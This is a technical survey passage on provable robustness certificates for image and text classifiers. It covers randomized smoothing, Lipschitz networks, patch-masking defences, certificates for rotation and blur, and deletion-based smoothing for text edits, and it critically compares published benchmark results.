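The highest L2 scores on ImageNet come from randomized smoothing with a denoiser. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Sun and colleagues build on this design, as do Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly and returns images that differ from the originals, so they searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on the results.

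For L-infinity, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, first trained a "teacher" network to resist attacks, without a proof of its robustness. De Palma then trained a "student" network to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping the student's own interval bounds tight enough for a verifier.

| Source | Norm and pictures | Model size | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy (radius) | Cost per picture |
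|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | L2, CIFAR-10 | 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) | One network run |
| Hu and colleagues | L2, ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) | One network run |
| Hu and colleagues | L2, ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% (1) | One network run |
| Sun and colleagues | L2, CIFAR-10 | 137 million, plus a small network that picks the noise level | 70.5% | 57.5% (0.25), 45.3% (0.5), 34.2% (0.75), 6.7% (2) | 22.6 seconds |
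| Sun and colleagues | L2, ImageNet | 857 million, plus a small network that picks the noise level | 74.0% | 60.6% (0.5), 48.0% (1), 33.6% (1.5), 17.0% (2) | At least 10,000 noisy copies |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | L2, CIFAR-10 | Denoiser and a 110-layer classifier | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 54.6% (0.75), 46.6% (1) | 10,000 noisy copies |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | L2, ImageNet | 639 million | 79% or 68%, depending on the noise | 74% (0.5), 64% (1), 56% (1.5), 40% (2), 29% (3) | 10,000 noisy copies |
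| De Palma | L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 7 layers | 81.6% | 64.6% (2/255) | About 11 seconds |
| De Palma | L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 7 layers | 55.1% | 35.5% (8/255) | About 1 second |
| Kaulen and colleagues | L-infinity, Tiny ImageNet | 7 layers | 39.8% | 30.7% (1/255) | Up to 1,000 seconds |
| De Palma | L-infinity, ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 | 7 layers | 28.2% | 14.0% (1/255) | About 24 seconds |

Each time for De Palma's networks is an average, calculated by dividing the estimated time for a whole test set by the number of pictures in it. The verifier could run for up to ten minutes on a single picture before timing out.

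Smoothing has improved a good deal since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 74% and 29% at the same radii, but they tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 74% could easily be anything from about 65% to 82% on a larger sample. The radii are still small in terms of what people can see. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a radius of 3 allows every pixel to change by about two brightness levels. The one-pixel shift described earlier would need a radius of 26, and the black sticker would need 43.

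Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, but some of the sharpest drops come from the method of proof. Sun and colleagues tested a denoised classifier with a single noise level, σ = 0.5. It certified 34.8% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2. With 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, the method cannot certify a radius above 3.20σ, or 1.6 here, so it could not have certified any picture at radius 2.

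Their method, which picks a noise level for each picture, avoids this sharp drop. But at each of the four ImageNet radii in the table, one of the fixed noise levels scored higher. At radius 1, for example, σ = 0.5 gave 52.4%, against 48.0% for the adaptive method. The adaptive method's advantage is that one system gives reasonable results at both small and large radii.

The Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues give guarantees that hold with certainty from a single run, but they certify far fewer images at larger radii. At radius 1 on ImageNet, their certified accuracy is 22.4%, less than half that of either smoothing method. Certified accuracy rises slowly with network size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, it was 22.9% at radius 1 with 64 million parameters and 30.0% with one billion. Hu and colleagues also had to train separate networks for radius 0.14 and radius 1, and the one for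 radius 1 lost 16 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. A radius of 0.14 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image is less than a tenth of a brightness level.

On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate at radius 0.42 covers every change of up to 1.9 levels out of 255 per colour value, nearly the 2 levels covered by an L-infinity certificate at radius 2/255. The L2 certificate also covers larger changes to a few values. Hu and colleagues certify 55.8% of images at the L2 radius of 0.42, and De Palma certifies 64.6% at the L-infinity radius of 2/255.

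Progress has nearly stopped at a radius of 8/255. De Palma lists SortNet, an earlier specialised network, as the best at this radius, with 40.4% certified accuracy and 54.8% accuracy on unaltered pictures. Kaulen and colleagues retuned plain interval training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, and got 35.4% certified accuracy, about the same as the newest methods for standard ReLU networks. Simple pictures allow much larger radii. On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, plain interval training certified 94% of test pictures against changes of 0.3 in every pixel.

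The L-infinity scores are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues, like De Palma, chose training settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose the settings, every method they tried did worse at 2/255. They also found that repeating the same training run could shift a score by about half a percentage point, so small differences between papers mean little.

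These verifiers work on fairly small networks. Kaulen and colleagues tested networks of five to nine layers with αβ-CROWN, which they call the state of the art on the basis of the 2025 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP). De Palma also trained an 18-layer network, but the exact verifier in that work didn't support its architecture. A faster, looser method certified 53.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2/255.

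### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger figures. A network trained without noisy pictures reached 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L2 radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1. Certifying a picture takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for standard smoothing with 100,000 copies. The speedup is larger on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, where certifying one picture with a compact network took 691 seconds by standard smoothing and 1.4 seconds by the new method.

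The speed comes from not running the network on noisy copies. The method works as follows.

1. It runs the network once on the clean picture and calculates how fast the network's internal features change as each colour value changes.
2. It assumes that the features keep changing at that rate, in a straight line, however large the noise is. This gives a bell-shaped distribution for the network's scores under noise.
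3. It replaces that distribution with a similar one, called a Dirichlet distribution, that is easy to sample from.
4. It draws 100,000 samples, counts how often the top label wins, calculates a lower limit on $p_A$ and puts it into the usual formula for the radius.

The lower limit in the last step is valid for the Dirichlet distribution, but the smoothing theorem requires a lower limit on how often the real network returns the label. Obtaining that limit requires a bound on the error of the straight-line assumption. Lin and colleagues introduce the assumption for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 size of about 28. Their error theorem covers only step 3, where one distribution replaces the other. It contains an unspecified constant and is accurate only when the scores vary little.

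Lin and colleagues' own results show how far off the approximation can be. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires the top label to receive at least 84% of the votes. The approximation puts the correct label above that level for 81.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures. When they counted the real votes of a network trained without noise, they could confirm this for only 0.8%. On ImageNet, the figures at the same radius were 58.2% and 0.2%.

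The paper states that the method preserves formal guarantees, but the method's scores are estimates that rest on the local linear approximation, so they don't belong in a table of certified accuracies. The theorem applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network. Here that vote is usually wrong or too close to decide, though the original network may well be accurate on clean pictures.

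### What a score guarantees

Mangal and colleagues proved that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attacker who stays within the radius. In symbols, let $x$ be a randomly drawn picture with true label $y$, let $R(x)$ be its certified radius, and let $A$ be any attack that moves a picture by at most $r$. Then

$$P\big(f(A(x)) = y\big) \;\ge\; P\big(f(x) = y \text{ and } R(x) \ge r\big).$$

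The right-hand side is certified accuracy. An attacker who starts from a correctly labelled picture with a certificate at radius $r$ can only reach pictures that get the same label. Every picture counted on the right is therefore also counted on the left, so the inequality holds. The attacker may still succeed on other pictures.

A large enough ball includes pictures of other things, for which $y$ is the wrong label, so the theorem requires the true label to stay the same throughout each ball. For a classifier to label every picture correctly and certify all of them at radius $r$, pictures from different classes must also be more than $2r$ apart. Otherwise their balls would overlap, and any point in the overlap would need two labels.

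At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, every picture's ball contains the same plain grey picture, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. No classifier could therefore certify pictures of two different classes at that radius. At 8/255 the problem hardly arises for photographs, because such small changes don't turn a frog into an aeroplane, and low scores at that radius must have another cause.

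One possible cause is that the network is robust but the verifier can't prove it. De Palma's results distinguish this from real weakness because they include accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The network's true worst-case accuracy is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under attack, since a successful attack shows that a picture isn't safe.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Radius | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
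|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, so the gaps are approximate. At 2/255, the teacher's true worst-case accuracy could be between about 1% and 73%. The student is slightly less accurate under attack, but its range is much narrower, at about 64% to 71%. At 8/255, the student's lower and upper bounds almost meet, so a better verifier would raise its certified accuracy very little. The student fails on most images at this radius, and a much higher score would require a different network.

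The theorem is about an average over pictures drawn from the same source as the test set, so the score doesn't apply to a camera whose pictures are darker or blurrier than those in the test set. The theorem also assumes that the attacker has to start from a randomly drawn picture, but many of the attackers described earlier don't.

### Certifying each input in use

Mangal and colleagues also argue for computing a certificate for each input while a system is in use. An operator can learn from a test score that about two thirds of pictures are safe, but not whether a new picture is one of them. The new picture has no label, and an attacker may already have changed it.

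An operator receives a picture $z$, which an attacker may have made by moving an original picture $x$ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Distance is symmetric, so $x$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $z$. If $z$ has a certificate at radius $\epsilon$, the model gives both pictures the same label. The operator therefore knows, without having seen $x$, that any such attack didn't change the label.

A system could act on an answer only if its certified radius is at least $\epsilon$, and otherwise refuse or pass the picture to a person. Using the CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues, with $\epsilon$ = 0.14 and no attacker, the system would accept a correct answer for 81.7% of pictures. Without this rule, it would be correct for 92.7%. The rule would therefore make it withhold a correct answer for 11 of every 100 pictures.

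An attacker can cause more refusals, because moving a picture by 0.14 can reduce its certified radius by up to 0.14. A picture is therefore sure to pass the check after an attack only if its radius was originally at least 0.28, which is true of 68.6% of pictures for this network. The attacker can't make the system accept a wrong answer that it wouldn't have given anyway, but could make it refuse up to 24 of every 100 pictures that it would normally get right.

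The system may also accept some wrong answers when there is no attacker. The network mislabels 7.3% of unaltered pictures, and some of those may have certificates too. Certified accuracy doesn't count them, so the published scores don't show how many there are. This could matter much more for the ImageNet network at radius 1, which mislabels 59% of unaltered pictures.

Checking every input also has to be fast enough for the application. A car could compute a Lipschitz certificate for each camera frame. Sun and colleagues found that smoothing took 14 to 23 seconds per small picture on a desktop graphics card, which might be fast enough for a moderation queue or a medical scan, but not for a car.

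### Certificates and altered inputs

Cullen and colleagues consider the same situation from the point of view of the operator, who sees only $z$. They proved that a certificate does not show whether anybody has attacked the input. The program computes the certificate from only the model and the received picture, so the same file gets the same certificate whether it arrived honestly or through an attack.

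An operator therefore can't use the size of a certified radius to tell whether a picture has been attacked. Unaltered pictures often have small radii, like the 11 in 100 above. An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can keep altering a picture until the wrong label has a large radius, and researchers have done this.

Suppose a car's sign reader acts only on answers with a certified L2 radius of at least 1, because its designers expect attackers to change the photograph by no more than that. The model labels a photograph "speed limit" with a certified radius of 1.2. The table lists some ways this could have happened.

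| What happened | Is this possible? | Is the label right? | Did an attack change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera photographed a speed-limit sign | Yes | Yes | No |
| The camera photographed a stop sign, and the model misread it | Yes | No | No |
| The model would have misread the stop sign anyway, and an attacker changed the photograph by up to 1 | Yes | No | No |
| An attacker put a sticker on a stop sign that the model would have read correctly, an L2 change of 43 | Yes | No | Yes |
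| The model would have read the stop sign correctly, and an attacker changed the photograph by up to 1 | No | – | – |

Mangal and colleagues' argument rules out the last row. Cullen and colleagues' theorem means that the operator can't tell from the certificate which of the other four rows is true. The two results are compatible, and the certificate is valid in all four cases.

The radius does give some information about how much an attacker must have changed the image, because two certified balls with different labels can't overlap. If the clean photograph had the label "stop" with a certified radius of 0.5, and the received one has the label "speed limit" with a radius of 1.2, then the two pictures are at least 1.7 apart. A larger certificate on a wrong label therefore requires a larger change to the original, but a sticker can easily change a picture by 1.7.

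The two papers disagree about how much it is worth to rule out that last row. If the designers are right that nobody can change the photograph by more than 1, the only wrong answers that pass the check are mistakes the model would have made without an attacker, and ordinary testing can estimate how common those are. In that case, certifying each input gives the operator a security guarantee. If attackers can also use stickers, some of the accepted answers will be wrong because of an attack, and the certificates won't help the operator find them. Neither theorem can show which case applies to a system, because both assume the attacker's limits.

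## Proofs for patches and image transformations

The black sticker in the earlier example changes a photograph by 43 in L2, far more than any certified radius on ImageNet. But it covers only 5% of the pixels, all in one place. A rotation moves nearly every pixel, but one number, the angle, specifies it. Researchers have used these two facts to prove robustness to changes that people can easily see.

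### How a patch certificate works

A patch is a change of any size within one region of an image, or on an object placed in the scene. Patch certificates depend only on how much of the picture the patch can reach, regardless of the change's L2 size.

Derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, limits a patch's influence by showing the classifier only a small part of the image at a time. Suppose a classifier guesses the label from a vertical band 19 pixels wide, and does so for all 224 starting positions, with bands that run off the right edge continuing at the left. The label with the most votes wins. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so it can change at most 50 votes.

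Say a clean picture of a stop sign gets 170 votes for "stop", 40 for "speed limit" and 14 for other labels. At worst, the patch moves 50 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins by 120 to 90. "Stop" therefore wins whatever an attacker prints on the patch. If the clean vote were 145 to 65, the patch could turn it into 95 to 115, so there would be no certificate. In general, a patch that touches $m$ bands can reduce the lead by up to $2m$, so a certificate requires a lead greater than $2m$.

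A narrow band leaves out most of the picture, which makes the classifier less accurate. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the picture and shows the classifier the rest. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied it to road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), using pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and patches of up to 20 by 20. They used 36 square masks, each 38 pixels wide and starting 19 pixels after the previous one, so that at least one mask covers the whole patch wherever it is.

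1. It classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they don't, it takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds every other mask to it in turn. If the copy's label never changes, the defence returns that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean picture, the program checks all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs. If the classifier gives the right label in all 666 cases, no patch of the stated size can change the result.

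To see why, let M be a mask that covers the patch. The copy masked with M looks the same with or without the patch. Suppose the patch causes the classifier to label 35 of the 36 copies "speed limit", and only the copy masked with M is labelled "stop". The defence retests that copy with every second mask. It gets "stop" each time, because these are among the 666 cases the classifier got right on the clean picture, so it returns "stop" despite the other 35 labels.

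Suppose the patch causes only five copies to be misclassified and the other 31 are classified as "stop". The defence retests each of the five with a set of second masks that includes M. Because M hides the patch, the copy's label changes to "stop" and it fails the test. The majority label, "stop", therefore stands. If all 36 copies receive the same label, that label is correct because the copy masked with M is classified correctly.

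### Certified accuracy against patches

The figures below are for vision transformers on ImageNet. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured PatchCleanser, and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the other methods. PatchCURE (2024) is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT (2024) is a vote-splitting method. A patch covering 0.5% of the picture is 16 pixels wide, and one covering 2% is 32 pixels wide.

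| Method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified, 0.5% patch | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 84% | – | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| PatchCURE | 81–82% | 63.5% | – | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | – | 39.5% | – |
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | – | 41.2% | – |

Lyu and colleagues report higher numbers for their own method, CertMask, with 77.6%, 75.5% and 74.0% for patches of 1%, 2% and 3%. CertMask uses only one round of masks, placed so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions on the masked copies disagree and one label has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

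The paper's four theorems are about how many masks it takes to cover every patch, but they don't prove that the correct label wins the vote. Suppose that, of 100 masked copies, the six that hide the patch are classified as "stop". If the attacker's patch leaves one other copy classified as "stop", that label has seven votes, the rule for six votes doesn't apply, and "speed limit" wins with 93. An attacker who knows the rule could aim for this. The CertMask figures therefore need a further proof before we can compare them with those in the table.

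Patch certificates also depend heavily on what the pictures show. With a normally trained network, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of German traffic signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, although the defended network labelled 96.1% of unaltered signs correctly. The defence's masks caused this low rate, because speed-limit signs look alike once a mask hides the digits. In a smaller network that the researchers examined closely, none of the 651 speed-limit pictures got a certificate. Training the larger network on signs with pairs of masks over them raised its certified accuracy to 60.0% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered signs by 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers added real adversarial patches, the defended network labelled 85.7% of signs correctly, up from 74.6% before the new training. They designed these patches to fool the network without its defence,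 so a patch designed to beat the defence could lower accuracy further, but not below the certified 60.0% on the same signs.

### Patched pictures that reach the operator

Zhou and colleagues proved that the older masking certificates fail when the picture an operator receives already has a patch that fools the network. Certifying that picture requires every masked copy of it to get the same label as the picture itself. But if the picture had a certificate before the patch changed its label, the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the original label, so the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns the right label, but the operator has no proof that it is right.

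MRCert solves this by testing up to four masks at once, which lets it certify a received picture against one further patch. The original must then have the same label, because it differs from the received picture by only one patch, as in the earlier argument for small balls. However, this method lowers the score. MRCert guarantees both the right label and a certificate after any attack with a 16-pixel patch for 38.7% of ImageNet pictures, and for 15.6% with 32-pixel patches. In a test on 500 attacked pictures, it gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1% of those in which a 16-pixel patch had fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none of them.

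A warning is easier to guarantee than a corrected label. Detectors that offer this guarantee raise an alarm if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the whole image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes one that, for patches covering 2% of the image, can certify almost every ImageNet image it labels correctly. Masks can also change the label of a clean image, which causes false alarms.

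### What patch certificates assume

Most of these proofs assume a single square patch, no larger than a size the defender chose in advance. They cover a round sticker if it fits inside the square. A strip of tape 5 pixels high and 224 wide has about the same area as a 32-pixel square, but no mask designed for that square would hide it.

Certifying a classifier against several stickers is harder still. Zhou and colleagues found that neither PatchCURE nor VOT could certify any 224 by 224 pixel picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover about 9% of the picture. The attack on a real sign classifier described earlier used several stickers, so a certificate for one patch would have covered it only if a single square of the permitted size could enclose them all.

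The proofs also assume that everything outside the patch stays exactly the same. This is true when an attacker edits a file, but a real sticker may cast a shadow or make the camera adjust its exposure, which would change other pixels.

### Smoothing over blur and brightness

Rotation, blur and recolouring are semantic changes, meaning that people notice them but the picture keeps its meaning. They are large in every Lp norm. Take the picture with a black left half and a white right half, and rotate it by 5 degrees. The border between the halves sweeps over about 1,100 pixels, which gives an L2 change of more than 50. But the attacker has chosen only one number. A certificate for rotation can therefore state a range of angles instead of a distance between pictures:

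$$f(\text{rotate}(x, \theta)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ between } -10^\circ \text{ and } 10^\circ.$$

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, adapted randomized smoothing to certificates of this kind. To certify brightness, their method makes many copies of the picture and adds one random amount to all the values in each copy, drawn from a bell curve. Then it takes a vote. If an attacker has already brightened the picture by $b$, and the method adds a random amount $\beta$, the result is the same as adding $b + \beta$ to the original. So the attacker has only moved the centre of the bell curve by $b$, and the smoothing theorem applies in one dimension. The label can't change as long as

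$$|b| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.4$. At that setting, a vote share above 84.1% certifies every brightness change of up to 40% of the range from black to white. Such a change can have an L2 size of 155, more than 50 times the largest radius in the benchmark results above.

Blur also adds up. If $\alpha$ is the square of the blur's width, blurring by 4 and then by 5 is the same as blurring by 9. An attacker can only add blur, not remove it, so the noise can be one-sided too. Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution, in which small amounts are common and large ones rare, gives larger ranges than a bell curve. With an average of 10, the certified range is

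$$\alpha < 10 \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)},$$

or about 39 if $p_A$ is 0.99. This covers a blur that spreads each pixel with a standard deviation of 6 pixels.

### Why rotation needs extra work

A rotated picture's pixels no longer line up with the original grid, so the software estimates new values by averaging neighbouring ones. This interpolation blurs the picture slightly each time, so rotating twice by 15 degrees gives a different picture from rotating once by 30. The argument for brightness therefore does not work for rotations, because randomly rotating an already rotated picture does not give the same result as a single rotation of the original.

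Li and colleagues got around this by returning to ordinary L2 certificates.

1. They rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles across the range.
2. For each rotated picture, they calculate a certified L2 radius by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels. Let $R$ be the smallest of these radii.
3. They calculate an upper limit $M$ on the L2 distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest of the rotated pictures from step 1.
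4. If all the rotated pictures get the same label and $M$ is less than $R$, every angle in the range has a proof.

The small balls overlap and cover the whole path that the picture takes as it turns. To account for the angles between samples, step 3 compares the pictures at extra angles and uses a Lipschitz bound for the gaps that remain. For CIFAR-10, the method used 556 main angles and 200 finer steps between each pair. The network has to classify noisy copies only at the main angles, but certifying one ImageNet picture still usually took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

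The table gives results for 500 ImageNet pictures. For comparison, it shows how an ordinary network performed when attackers searched for the worst change in the same range. That network classified 74.4% of unaltered pictures correctly.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, each up to 40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
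| Blur, standard deviation up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, up to 30 degrees either way | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Enlarging or shrinking by up to 30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |
| Blur up to 3.2 pixels, shift up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast up to 20% | 32.8% | 4.0% |
| Rotation up to 30 degrees and brightness up to 20% | 26.8% | 21.2% |
| The same, plus any L2 change up to 0.05 | 26.6% | 14.0% |

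The certified network is far better than the ordinary one for brightness and blur, but for rotation and resizing, certification does more harm than good. Rotation certificates require noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 46.2%. Under attack, the certified network classified 37.8% of rotated pictures correctly, hardly more than the ordinary network. For resizing, it classified 36.4% correctly, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network.

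The rows also come from separate classifiers, each with noise chosen for its own type of change, so a deployer can't add them together and claim protection against everything in the table. The combined rows allow an attacker to use all the listed changes at once, but when those include blur and shifts, the permitted ranges are much narrower than in the rows for single changes.

### Current results for rotation and camera movement

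Newer methods give guarantees that hold with certainty. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, treat each pixel's brightness as a function of the angle and draw one straight line below it and another above. They first fit the lines to a few sampled angles, then move them apart to allow for the angles in between. For example, if the gap between a pixel's brightness and the line can change by at most 0.4 per degree, and the program checks it every 0.01 degrees, no angle is more than 0.005 degrees from a check, so moving the line by 0.002 is enough. A bound-propagation verifier takes these lines as input.

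This method certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for all rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, in 1.9 seconds per image. An older method, DeepG, certified the same share but took 2,390 seconds on an ordinary processor. Smoothing reached 70.6% for the same range in 2021, with a different network and 99.9% confidence, so the recent gains are in speed and certainty. On Tiny ImageNet, the new method certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network that wasn't trained to withstand rotation.

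Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues point out that the same mathematics covers combined transformations, but their main experiments test one type at a time. Combinations would take much longer because the method divides each transformation's range into small pieces and would have to check every combination of pieces. With 20 pieces each for rotation, scaling and shearing, that would mean checking 8,000 cases per image.

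All these rotations turn a flat picture in place, but when a camera moves, nearby parts of an object grow and distant parts shrink. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the straight-line method to these perspective changes for flat objects such as road signs and runways. They assume that nothing blocks the view and the camera's lens distortion is known.

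The researchers tested CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained to resist pixel attacks. They could certify 69% of pictures as safe when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which only rotates the picture, but 7% when it turned sideways by up to 5 degrees. For traffic-sign networks, they could certify 0% for every type of movement, though the verifier often ran out of time. They also tested a network for pilots that detects whether a runway is visible. They could certify 16% of its pictures for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. This network had not been trained for robustness, so better training might raise these figures.

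An attacker who twists a stop sign on its post changes the image as if the camera had moved around the sign, a movement that combines a turn with a sideways shift. Durand and colleagues varied one movement at a time in their benchmark tests, so even a perfect score would not have covered this attack.

### Similarity that no formula describes

Each of these certificates covers an exactly defined set, such as all rotations up to 10 degrees. People also recognise a stop sign in fog, behind a branch or in a child's drawing, but as Mangal and colleagues pointed out, nobody has a formula for what such pictures have in common.

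A certificate could instead cover every picture that a second neural network rates as similar to the original. An attacker might then find a picture that people still see as a stop sign, but that the classifier labels "speed limit" and the second network rates as very different from the original. The certificate would not cover this picture. The second network might also rate a picture of something else as similar, and the certificate would then guarantee the wrong label for it. Mangal and colleagues conclude that any certificate that relies on a neural network to measure similarity in this way is unsound.

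That conclusion is too strong if the certificate claims only what it proves. A proof about the pictures that a particular network accepts can be correct even if the network is a poor judge of meaning. The best reply to their argument is to avoid judging the attacker's picture at all. A generative model $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, into a picture. If some of these numbers control fog or lighting, the certified set can be

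$$\{\,G(z') : \lVert z' - z \rVert \le r\,\}.$$

The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one long network and proves that the label stays the same for every code in this small ball. The code stands in for the pixels, as the angle does for a rotated picture, but a trained network replaces the formula for rotation. Because the generator is fixed, there is no judge for the attacker to fool.

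The proof then depends on whether the generator can produce the original picture and the changes the defender cares about, and whether its pictures keep their meaning throughout the ball. Developers can test these conditions on examples but can't prove them. An attacker who edits the file directly can also send a picture that the generator would never produce. A generator trained on foggy road scenes may give a useful guarantee about fog, but probably not about stickers.

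A related method, which Hanspal and Lomuscio published in 2023, works in the opposite direction. As Durand and colleagues describe it, an added encoder converts the picture into a latent code, and the verifier checks the network's behaviour for a range of codes. This is fast but requires changing the network. It also doesn't establish how far an attacker's change to the picture can move the code. A Lipschitz bound on the encoder would limit that distance. For example, if the certificate covers codes within a distance of 1, and the encoder can stretch distances by a factor of up to 50, the proof covers every pixel change of L2 size up to 0.02. For larger changes, such as fog, someone would still have to show that the code stays within range.

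## Proofs for text edits and jailbreak prompts

Randomized smoothing for images adds Gaussian noise to the brightness of each pixel, a method that can't be applied directly to text. A language model receives text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. If "prize" is number 4,017, adding 0.3 gives a number that belongs to no token, and adding 1 might give "penguin", because the numbering is unrelated to meaning. Researchers can instead add noise to a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it into. But attackers change the words themselves, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that certificates for embeddings typically don't cover even one inserted or deleted word.

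### Distances between texts

The radius of a text certificate is measured in edits. The simplest measure is the number of words an attacker replaces, which is the L0 norm applied to words. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. For example, "The film was good" and "The film was not good" are one word edit apart. The count also depends on whether the unit is a word or a character, since changing "free" to "fr33" replaces one word but two characters.

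In the film example, one edit reversed the meaning of the sentence. A classifier with a certificate at radius 1 for the original sentence must give both versions the same label, so it mislabels one of them. This problem hardly arises with tiny changes to photographs. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

Some older certificates reduce this problem by allowing only replacements from a list of synonyms. If each word of a ten-word sentence has four synonyms on the list, the certificate has to cover 5^10, or about 9.8 million, sentences. The attacker can replace every word at once but can't reorder, insert or delete words.

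### Certification by masking and deletion

Smoothing for text usually hides words instead of adding noise to them. Suppose a spam filter receives the ten-word message "Claim your free prize now by calling this number today". It classifies the message once for each of the 45 possible pairs of words, with the other eight words masked, and each result counts as one vote. Say 40 pairs vote "spam" and five vote "genuine". If an attacker replaces some words, only the pairs that include a replaced word can change their votes.

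| Words replaced | Pairs that include a replaced word | Fewest votes left for "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 9 | 31 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 | 24 | 16 |

"Spam" needs 23 votes to win, so the message is certified against replacing any two words with any others. The argument is the same as for a patch that touches a limited number of image bands. A long text has too many combinations to try them all, so the program samples them, as it does for images.

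Unlike masking, random deletion covers insertions, which change the number of words and move all the later ones. The program deletes each word with a fixed probability, closes the gaps and classifies what is left. If the attacker inserts "lovely" before "prize" and the program deletes "lovely", the remaining text could also have come from the original message.

Suppose the program deletes each word of a long email with probability 90%, and 95% of the shortened copies get the label "spam". If the attacker replaces $r$ words, the program deletes all of them with probability $0.9^r$, and the same deletions would then have produced the same shortened copy from the original email. The share of votes for "spam" can therefore fall by at most $1 - 0.9^r$:

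$$p_{\text{spam}} \ge 0.95 - (1 - 0.9^r).$$

The right-hand side is 0.54 for five words and 0.48 for six, so the certified radius is five. Insertions and deletions reduce the vote by less than replacements do, so the certificate covers any mixture of five edits.

Even if every copy gets the label "spam", the limit is six edits, because $0.9^6$ is 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is 0.48. Deleting more words raises this limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to use. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of long texts. For a collection of emails averaging 228 words, it keeps about 23 words of any long email and always deletes at least 90%. A 1,000-word email loses 97.7% of its words, which raises the limit from six replaced words to 29. An attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate, and most of the new mathematics in the paper deals with this. A variant, AdaptDel+, chooses how many words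 to keep by trying different numbers on training texts of similar length.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with CERT-ED, which deletes 90% of every text, and RanMASK, which masks 90%. Each cell below lists accuracy on unaltered texts, then the average certified radius in words, counting the radius as zero for misclassified texts.

| Texts (average length) | Ordinary model | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
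|---|---|---|---|---|---|
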